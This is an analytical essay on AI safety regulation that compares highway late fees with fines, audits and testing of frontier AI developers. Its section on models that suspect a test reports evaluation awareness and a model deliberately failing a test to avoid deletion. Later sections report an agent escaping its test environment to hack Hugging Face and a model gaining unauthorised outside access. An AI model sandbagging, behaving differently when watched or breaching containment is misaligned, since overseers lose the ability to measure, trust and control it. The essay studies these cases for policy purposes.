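An extension is fair if something outside the contractor's control delayed the project's completion and the extra time matches that delay. Builders normally work out which tasks are critical, meaning that any delay to them delays the whole project, and which have some slack.

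Suppose a utility company is ten days late in moving a cable. If the cable blocks the foundations of a bridge and everything else has to wait, the contractor should get ten more days. If it blocks only the installation of a sign, and that task has 15 days of slack, the contractor shouldn't get any.

A contractor may also be partly at fault for a delay. If it finishes 30 days late and the utility caused ten of those days, the contractor should pay for the other 20, so a buyer who excuses all 30 is doing it a favour. This may have happened in Maryland, where contractors used plan changes to contest the whole charge.

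Good records make it easier to tell avoidable delays from unavoidable ones. Minnesota's engineers noted each day which delays were avoidable, so they didn't have to rely on the contractor's explanation months later. An AI developer that rewrites its own safety framework, by contrast, can give itself an extension without anyone else examining the reason.

Refusing fair extensions, however, could lead contractors to cut corners. Lewis and Bajari estimate that fairly ordinary bad luck (one standard deviation) raised the value of an extra day to a Minnesota contractor by about $1,220, which is more than the average late charge of $1,140 a day in a subset of the contracts. Bad luck could therefore make it cheaper for a contractor to pay the charge than to catch up. If the charge had been many times higher and the engineer had refused to extend the deadline, the contractor would have had to catch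 up somehow, and might have done worse work when longer hours were not enough.

The earlier example of the safety report shows how this could happen in AI. Full testing took ten days longer than promised, and a late fee of $1 million a day made honest work ($8.75 million) more expensive than a thin report ($5 million). Suppose the testing took longer only because a government laboratory provided access to its equipment ten days late. With a ten-day extension, honest work would add nothing to the developer's costs. Even a five-day extension would reduce the cost of honest work to $3.75 million, less than that of the thin report. If the regulator refused any extension, it would give the developer a reason to cut corners because of a delay the developer didn't cause.

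If the regulator waives the fee after the deadline, the developer saves money, but its testers may already have rushed. Minnesota's contractors, by contrast, typically knew about a waiver while they were still working. Another standard contract in Assaad and Abdul-Malak's comparison, the NEC, requires the contractor and the project manager to warn each other as soon as either sees a possible delay. A similar rule for AI developers would let a regulator extend a deadline before anyone had cut back on testing.

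Developers would exploit such a rule if the regulator accepted every excuse. The regulator would have to judge the cause of a delay while testing was still under way, so it would need someone to follow the tests about as closely as Minnesota's engineers followed the roadworks.

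## What an AI developer could cut and who would notice

An AI developer's safety work consists of testing its models for dangerous abilities, building safeguards against misuse, protecting the weights from theft and publishing reports on all three. An outsider could spot some kinds of corner cutting within a day but might never learn of others.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

A thin test gives the model few attempts, involves few experts, examines an earlier version than the one on sale, or relies on whatever is quick to run. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. It could therefore no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because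 more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

A deadline puts slow studies at the most risk of being cut. A developer with 60 days could run every quick test and report the scores accurately, but leave out the slow study from which people might have learned something new.

Some developers have also spent less time on testing. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to assess its latest models, compared with months for some earlier ones. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Automated tests can be both faster and more thorough, so the number of days alone doesn't show whether the tests got worse.

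Another shortcut is to reuse old results. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a case at Google that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, documented. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3. It scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google promises in its safety framework to run new evaluations when an update materially improves performance.

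A spokesperson said that the existing evaluations applied because the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that further evaluations had shown the launch to be safe. The following week, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. The Midas Project suspects that the updated mode had run on the new model from the start. If so, people used a new frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of the old one.

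The watchdog could raise the question because a public score had jumped. To judge how hard the testers tried, outsiders would normally need the developer's records and a version of the model without its safeguards. A weak test might be discovered within weeks if another laboratory gets better results from the same model. Otherwise it might stay hidden until someone does harm with the ability it missed.

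### Safeguards against misuse

The main safeguards are classifiers, filters that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. A weak filter stops obvious requests but misses reworded ones, or covers only some of the ways people reach the model. Safeguards are the easiest of the four kinds of work to check from outside, because anyone with an account can try to get past the filters on a public product. Filters on private routes are harder for outsiders to check.

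*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The company first deployed models with these filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms that contractors use to give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so nobody could find the traffic later without going back to the raw transcripts.

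Anthropic then had one of its models read every message people sent during those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, so the harm may have been slight. But people attacking the public product would probably never have found the gap, however skilled they were.

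Nothing in Constantin's account suggests that a deadline caused the mistake. The mistake is relevant to penalties mainly because Anthropic found the gap and published it. If every such admission carried a fine, a developer would have less reason to search 133 million exchanges for evidence of its own mistakes.

A developer can also leave out a safeguard by reading its own rules narrowly. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it classified the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project interpreted OpenAI's framework as requiring such a model to have safeguards against misalignment, which is when a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

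OpenAI defended itself by saying that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to evaluate. Zvi and the researcher Steven Adler concluded that the wording was clear. Gallagher points out that no independent body could settle the dispute before the model shipped.

### Security of the model weights

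Weak security may keep out ordinary hackers but do little to stop an employee with access to the model weights from stealing them. Outsiders can see almost none of a developer's security, and the developer has good reason to keep the details secret. Hired testers can try to break in if the developer permits it. Otherwise, only a theft would reveal a weakness, and the developer may not notice the theft because copying the weights leaves the originals in place.

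Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the same month it activated the ASL-3 protections. ASL-3 is the company's name for the protections it requires for models above certain danger thresholds. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered. On 14 May, in what it called a minor revision, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders.

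Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that staff disagreed about what the standard meant. Some believed it required that even a sophisticated technical employee with authorised access be unable to steal the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time they had. Others understood it to require less, and he thinks the company probably meets that weaker standard. The amendment may have clarified a confusing rule, or it may have weakened the rule shortly before the company had to meet it. Unlike a road builder, who can't rewrite the specification before an inspection, the company can amend its own standard, and an outsider can't easily tell which of the two happened.

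The same standard drew attention to one measure, a limit on how fast data can leave the company's network. Because weights are large files, such a limit slows their theft. At 10 megabytes a second, a thief would need about 28 hours to copy a terabyte. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that the focus on weights caused the company to underinvest in many smaller improvements that protect against a wider range of attacks. This is a mild version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask problem, and it arose without any payment for the favoured task.

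### Published reports

A developer can meet a deadline by publishing an incomplete report. xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025, the month of the deadline agreed in Seoul, but the draft consisted largely of placeholders. A more complete version followed in August, six months late. xAI might have owed nothing under a late fee that depended only on whether a document existed.

The August version contained one exact rule, that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to Gallagher, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater for models that carry out tasks on their own. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%. That is what we would expect if a developer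 worked on a model until it passed and then stopped, though one result just inside a limit proves little.

Other reports are published after the model they describe is released. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Google explained that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. But people could use the model during those weeks, so calling the release experimental made little difference to anyone relying on the model card.

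Anybody can check a report's date and headings on the day it is published, but assessing its argument takes longer. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined that argument using unpublished material. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim. By October, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) was summarising METR's position as questioning the method but affirming that the risk was low. A regulator would have to decide whether to penalise a developer for a poor argument whose conclusion is probably right.

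### The policy that put pressure on its own tests

Anthropic's old policy implied that once the company reached the next danger thresholds, it would have to protect its model weights against state-backed hackers before going further. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have that security in place by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting it so severely that the effect would be similar.

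Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, removed the implied promise to pause. It turned the tougher security standards into recommendations for the whole industry and introduced the Risk Reports and the roadmap of non-binding goals. GovAI notes that Anthropic kept the protections it already had. The company said it could instead have defined the higher safeguards to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

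Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a franker reason for it. He says that declaring a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to the company, with little visible benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards were on track, but he adds, "I don't think we have actually made unreasonable calls".

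Anthropic made one of these calls on 10 February, two weeks before the new policy. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have obliged the company to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks from misaligned goals. Anthropic admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, so it did much of the work that the threshold would have required. Still, pressure could easily influence a judgement that subjective.

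Karnofsky is not a neutral witness, because he had been pushing for the change for about a year and criticism of the old policy makes his own look better. But his account is also unflattering to Anthropic, since it says the company's safety judgements were under pressure. GovAI also accepts that the old thresholds gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached them. There is decent evidence that the commitment created pressure to play down risks, but no evidence that it changed a particular decision, though an outsider would have struggled to find out if it had.

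The old policy also improved some safety work. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models would be easier to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons without something like it. Stopping such tricks required help from many departments with other priorities. Engineers had to build filters into the company's products, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partners who sold the models had to run the same filters. A public goal with the leadership's support got them to cooperate, though he isn't sure the result was worth the effort.

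He thinks the difference is whether a target is achievable. People will work hard to reach an ambitious target they believe they can meet. If the people carrying out a requirement think it unreasonable, they may try to satisfy its letter and neglect its spirit. That fits the earlier cost example, except that here honest compliance could have meant years without a new model.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic said that Anthropic employees had claimed more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company against later temptation. Another objection was that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. A third was that if no developer commits to proving that its risks are low, releasing models without proof will become standard practice.

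Karnofsky replied that he had always expected a completely new kind of policy to change fundamentally. He granted that the complaints about broken promises probably had some truth to them, but said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also defended the changes in October as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz.

The critics are right that a promise loses much of its value if whoever made it can drop it when it becomes expensive. But keeping the promise would have left the company judging its own models while facing an enormous loss if it judged them dangerous. Karnofsky's solution was to reduce the loss. The alternative is to keep the consequence and have somebody else judge the models. A fine for releasing a model that has crossed a threshold would make the original problem worse if the developer were still the judge,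 because the developer would lose even more by admitting that the model had crossed it.

It is too early to say whether the new policy has made Anthropic more candid. Constantin reports that in August 2026, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. The change fits Karnofsky's prediction that honesty would become easier, but the company may have made it simply because its newer models are riskier.

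On 6 October, almost three months ahead of the target date, Anthropic also completed its roadmap goal of finding jailbreaks automatically. The goal was probably not a formality, although early completion can be a sign of a padded deadline, as it was on some highways. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company had only "moderate confidence" of success when it set the goal.

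### What auditors would add

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that independent experts use confidential information to verify developers' safety claims. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | What the audit can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of particular systems, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
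| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more confidential access and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | A fuller picture that takes still fewer of the company's claims for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company is not deceiving the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

An AAL-1 audit of Anthropic's public models would probably have missed the gap in its filters, because the filters worked on those models. An AAL-2 auditor might have asked for a list of every route to the models and checked that each one had filters and logs. METR's review also suggests that an outsider with some confidential access can spot a weak argument.

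Deliberate corner cutting is harder to catch. Only an AAL-4 audit could rule out that a developer ran poor tests and hid it, and nobody can yet perform one. Whether a late fee encourages thin reports depends heavily on the chance of catching them, and nobody has measured how likely an AAL-1 or AAL-2 audit would be to do so.

An auditor's independence matters as well as its access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and want rules to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also suggest a separate body to check the auditors, and urge research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

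Anthropic took a small step in this direction in April 2026, when it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. According to GovAI, the company argues that broader outside review isn't feasible yet because no well-established organisations exist to do it. GovAI responds that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to work with them.

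An audit is also only as demanding as the standard it checks against. Gallagher points out that Anthropic wrote a separate and much thinner compliance framework to satisfy California's law. An auditor who checked whether the company had followed that document would probably find that it had, and the public would learn little about the models.

Even a good audit goes out of date quickly because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw it when those conditions change. If an auditor hired under the White House accord examined a company only once, the audit would therefore soon provide very little assurance.

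### Models that suspect a test

Auditors and developers both depend on test results, but a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model in one of its studies, when asked, could reliably tell the institute's test scenarios from real use.

Models that recognize an evaluation often don't say so unprompted. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A tester who relied on the model's own statements would miss most cases of evaluation awareness.

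*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a stricter measure that Anthropic applied to its newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge then scored whether awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

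A model can recognise a test without acting on that knowledge, so the 43% can't be compared with the 80% for Opus 4.6. cheema mainly complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect that awareness had on the model's behaviour.

How often a model suspects it is being tested affects how safe it appears. In an invented example, a model misbehaves 1% of the time in real use but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 40% of tests, testers will measure a misbehavior rate of 0.6%. If a later version suspects 90% of tests, they will measure 0.1%. The later version would appear six times safer, even though it behaves no better in real use.

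Tests of dangerous abilities can also go wrong because a model may deliberately do badly. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. If a model did this on a test for weapons knowledge, the developer could honestly report that the model had not crossed the threshold.

Developers know about the problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues warned more generally that AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening in the models AISI tests before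 release.

Making a test realistic enough that a model doesn't detect it takes time, and a developer in a hurry could skip that work. The results might then look better, because a model that detects a test may behave well during it. By contrast, a road crew that saves time by rolling the asphalt less risks a worse density result.

### How this compares with sampling asphalt

Oversight of AI developers has parts of each of the three things Kentucky's inspectors had: a written range for asphalt density, a standard way to measure it, and the authority to take samples and adjust the contractor's pay.

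Developers mostly write their own measures and can change them. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. One clarified the threshold for automating AI research, and another revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Frequent revisions make sense while the science is changing fast, but a regulator can't fairly fine a developer unless both know which version applied at the time of the alleged breach.

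Some tests are fairly repeatable. Two teams can run the same set of attacks against the same filter and compare how many get through. This is about as close as AI testing comes to the repeatability of measuring an asphalt core. The results of a search for a model's most dangerous ability depend far more on the testers' skill and persistence.

Developers can also promise more precision than their tests can support. Anthropic's original policy mentioned a sixfold safety buffer to account for growth in a model's scale between tests. In October 2024, the company admitted that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this buffer. Its techniques could not give confident predictions, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates.

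AI also has independent inspectors, and METR and AISI have both found problems that developers had reason to care about. However, these inspectors generally depend on the developer for access, whereas a road builder can't refuse to have its asphalt sampled.

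## Fines for AI developers: triggers, amounts and enforceability

California law already allows the state to fine frontier developers, New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Commission gained similar powers on 2 August 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the two state laws with one enacted in Illinois. The effect of such a fine depends on what triggers it, because a developer can avoid a fine for missing a deadline by hurrying and a fine for breaking its own promises by making fewer of them.

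### What California and New York punish

California's SB 53 applies in full to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives four grounds for a fine:

- failing to publish or submit a required document that complies with the law;
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about following the company's own safety framework;
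- failing to report a critical safety incident, normally within 15 days of discovering it;
- failing to comply with the company's own framework.

The maximum is $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

New York's RAISE Act has the same four grounds for fines. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The governor had signed these amendments by 27 March, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the original limits as $10 million and $30 million. California's legislators had also cut their maximum from $10 million before passing SB 53.

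Both laws require a developer to publish a transparency report no later than the day it releases a new model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outsiders were involved. Neither law sets a calendar deadline for the report, so a developer that isn't ready can delay the release, and the pressure to hurry comes mainly from the launch date rather than the fine.

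Neither law specifies how thorough the assessments must be. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis of an earlier draft, that the bill set no particular standards for developers' plans. A company that ran one day of weak tests and described them accurately could therefore comply. The state could fine the company only if its framework had promised more or if it had misled people about what it did. It could not be fined for misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

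The two states differ more over deadlines. By default, developers must send officials a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule and tell the state, but in New York a state office has to agree. New York also allows only 72 hours to report an incident. This period starts when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe so, which means it can't gain time by delaying its formal conclusion.

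New York has one true late fee, of $1,000 a day. It applies to a registration form that lists the developer's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and to any false information on the form that the developer fails to correct. A daily charge is sensible here because doing less safety work would hardly help a company complete the form sooner.

### Enforcement in the states

The earlier dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex involved the first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the law requires very little of companies, which is to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing state law.

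That office was already building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), although its best-known AI case concerned sexual images, not safety testing. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and a dozen others (2026), still leaves open how detailed developers' frameworks should be. Until California settles that, a developer can't be sure what it has to deliver, and a court would have little basis for judging whether it had complied.

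SB 53 also did not cover the most serious incident so far, in which an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment in the summer of 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The law's sponsor, Scott Wiener, called this a mistake, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The final text counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July 2025 draft also counted property damage, so it might have covered the hack. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, has since asked the state to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The attorney general and a state senator have introduced a broader bill to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI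 guardrails*.

SB 53 could expose weak testing because it protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general. Their position is roughly like that of the field staff on highway projects, who noticed flaws that their managers did not. But if an employee reports a weak test, the state has grounds for a fine only if the company promised a better test or misdescribed the one it ran.

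### The EU's wider power

Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so only if the provider, intentionally or negligently, infringed the Act's rules, failed to provide requested information properly, or failed to comply with certain other requests.

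The Act requires companies that build the most powerful models to evaluate the dangers and take steps to limit them. Unlike the two states, the Commission can therefore punish inadequate safety work directly, so a developer that wrote a weak framework and followed it perfectly could still owe a fine.

| Law | Lateness | Broken self-written promise | False statement | Inadequate safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
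| SB 53 | Yes, for required documents and incident reports | Yes | Yes | Only if it breaks the developer's own framework |
| RAISE Act | Yes, plus $1,000 a day for the registration form | Yes | Yes | Only if it breaks the developer's own framework |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for example for overdue answers to the Commission | Not in itself | Yes, in answers to the Commission | Yes |

The Commission's first inquiries concern the Hugging Face hack and a second incident, in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that the companies had already volunteered documents but that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces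 these rules, found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office had asked developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

By 6 December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

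The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the EU's largest advantage over the states shrinks, because much of the work a hurried developer might skimp on happens before release. Neither case involves a missed deadline, so even a large fine would provide little evidence about whether fines for lateness harm safety work.

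### A maximum fine and a day's revenue

Anthropic's October revenue rate of $81 billion a year is about $222 million a day. The table shows how long a company with that revenue would need to take in the amount of each fine.

| Fine | Amount | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| New York's late fee for one day | $1,000 | Less than half a second |
| SB 53 maximum per violation | $1 million | About 6½ minutes |
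| New York maximum for a later violation | $3 million | About 19 minutes |
| The $10 million maximum that both states dropped | $10 million | About 65 minutes |
| EU maximum, if annual turnover were $81 billion | $2.43 billion | About 11 days |

The SB 53 maximum of $1 million equals about eight minutes of revenue if we instead use the company's reported third-quarter figure of $16.8 billion. Revenue isn't profit, so a fine hurts more than these times suggest, but $1 million is tiny by any measure.

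The EU figure makes the maximum fine look larger relative to current revenue than it is, because the Commission uses the previous year's turnover and these companies are growing fast. If a developer took in $10 billion last year and now earns at an annual rate of $81 billion, the maximum would be $300 million, or about a day and a third of current revenue. The €15 million alternative matters only to companies with turnover below €500 million.

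SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have capped civil penalties at 10% of the cost of training the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones. On a $500 million training run, the caps would be $50 million and $150 million. Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, objected that training costs may have little to do with danger and wanted penalties to reflect the risk a system creates. Basing penalties on risk is better in principle, but a court can establish training costs far more easily than it can estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

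### Probability times amount

A fine deters a company only in proportion to the chance that the company will have to pay it. Suppose there is a 40% chance that someone discovers a cursory safety test, a 50% chance that the state then sues and a 50% chance that it wins. The company has a 10% chance (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5) of being fined, so if the maximum fine is $1 million, the expected penalty is at most $100,000. Even a 1% chance of a $2.43 billion fine would carry an expected penalty of $24.3 million.

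These amounts affect whether a developer submits a late report or a thin one. In the earlier example, a developer needed 70 days to finish tests it had promised in 60. Facing a 10% chance of a $50 million fine for thin testing, it switched to a thin report once the late fee passed about $540,000 a day. The expected fine of $5 million works out to $500,000 for each of the ten late days, but the threshold is slightly higher because the developer could reduce its late fees by paying to finish a little sooner. If the maximum fine were $1 million, with the same 10% chance, it would switch at about $10,000 a day. When the fine for thin testing is that small, even a modest late fee can push a developer to test less thoroughly.

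SB 53 doesn't specify whether a document that is ten days late counts as one violation or ten. If a court counted each day separately, a careful developer could owe up to $10 million, while one that published a thin but accurate report on time might owe nothing. For now, a single violation seems the more natural reading, and a single $1 million fine is probably too small to make a company rush important tests.

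The fine may also be too small to make a developer publish the required report on time. If a new model brings in an extra $2 million a day, a developer that releases it without the report can earn back the maximum fine in 12 hours. Bad publicity and the prospect of further fines would also discourage this, but the fine alone gives the developer little reason to wait.

### When a small fine made people later

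A small fine can be worse than none. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested this in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m. When some came late, a teacher had to stay behind, but the parents paid nothing.

Gneezy and Rustichini recorded late arrivals at ten day-care centres for four weeks. Six of the centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child whose parent was more than ten minutes late. Lateness at those six rose over the next few weeks and settled at roughly twice its earlier level. It did not rise at the other four, which had no fine. The six centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks, but lateness there stayed high until the study ended about a month later.

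One explanation is that parents felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. Another is that parents did not know how the centre would react to lateness, and learned from the fine that the worst consequence was mild. Either could explain why lateness stayed high after the centre dropped the fine.

The experiment tested only one small fine at ten centres. Parents paid about 1,400 shekels a month for a place, so a single fine added less than 1% to their bill. A fine of 500 shekels would almost certainly have made parents arrive on time. The study also measured only punctuality and did not look at the quality of anyone's work.

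The effect could be weaker for AI companies than for parents, because an official finding that a company broke its safety promises would be news, so a fine might increase the shame instead of replacing it. But the second explanation fits AI quite well. Before a law sets a maximum, executives may worry that breaking a safety commitment will bring an unknown and severe response. Once they know the maximum is $1 million, they may treat it as an ordinary cost of launching early.

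### The incentive to promise less

A larger fine would deal with that problem, but it could give developers more reason to keep their commitments vague. Suppose a developer can promise in its framework either that 20 biologists will each test a new model for 100 hours, or that it will arrange "appropriate expert testing". It estimates a 10% chance each year of breaking the precise promise and paying the maximum fine. If that fine is $1 million, the precise promise has an expected cost of $100,000 a year, which the company might accept to protect its reputation. If the fine is $2.43 billion, the expected cost is $243 million a year, and the company's lawyers would insist on the vague version.

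California's SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, such as setting danger thresholds and protecting model weights. New York's law is stricter, requiring a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" them, but under both laws the developer chooses the substance. Both states also let a developer weaken its framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a company that expects to miss a promise can remove it first.

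The evidence that fines have already had this effect is weak. In the best example, which Gallagher gives, Anthropic wrote a separate and much less detailed framework to comply with California's law, so the state may be unable to fine it for breaking the commitments in its main policy. Anthropic also weakened the main policy about eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but Karnofsky gives other reasons for the change. Many developers used phrases like "may consider" before any state could fine them, so vague wording today doesn't prove that the law caused it. Researchers would need to compare each company's commitments before and after fines became possible.

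Reputation, however, gives companies a reason to promise more. Customers, employees and officials may think less of a company whose framework is obviously empty, and critics can attack the justification it must give for each change. With fines as low as California's, the harm to a company's reputation could easily outweigh the legal risk of promising more.

### Whether minimum standards solve it

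*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that a federal regulator set minimum standards for every developer's framework. The standards would cover dangers including biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. Each company would have to explain in its framework how it tests for each danger, why those tests are sufficient and which results require a response. Government examiners would check whether the company follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough.

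Under this plan, a developer couldn't escape a penalty by promising almost nothing. ARI would also stop the regulator from lowering the level of safety between reviews, so developers couldn't weaken their promises together.

A minimum doesn't remove the incentive to promise only the minimum, though. ARI expects the regulator to raise the standard when a developer demonstrates something better. That could discourage a company from showing that a demanding test is feasible, because it would then have to run the test every time. But its competitors would have to run it too, and a company that already does the test well might like that. A regulator would also have to write standards for tests that are still changing, and a standard that counts hours or experts could itself lead to more corner cutting.

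ARI would penalise knowingly false statements but protect a company that corrects its own filing errors in good faith. It would never penalise a company solely for making a truthful disclosure. Developers would therefore still have a reason to look for gaps like Anthropic's missing filters.

The EU already separates legal duties from voluntary promises. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, but the Act's duties still apply to it. A developer therefore can't avoid a fine by refusing to sign, although the code's details might have made a breach easier to prove.

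### What the federal proposals would punish

Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three main proposals, all of which would let the government block dangerous models.

- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The offence would be releasing without approval, so a developer would gain nothing by declaring its own tests complete.
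- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That punishes harm, whatever the developer promised and whenever it published its report.
- **The FRONTIER Act**, in Representative Lori Trahan's revised version, sets no binding federal safety standards. A penalty for breaking a self-written promise would therefore have the same weakness as California's.

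Anthropic has suggested basing penalties on revenue, which would keep the maximum fine from becoming trivial as a company grows. But a revenue-based fine for broken promises would also give companies more reason to promise less, so it works best for false statements and for breaches of standards the company didn't write.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) compares the blueprints that OpenAI and Anthropic published in June. Anthropic proposed testing modeled on aviation regulation, with the government able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails. The more valuable the model, the more revenue its developer automatically loses from a block. If a model would bring in an extra $2 million a day, a 30-day block costs the developer $60 million, or 60 times the maximum penalty under SB 53.

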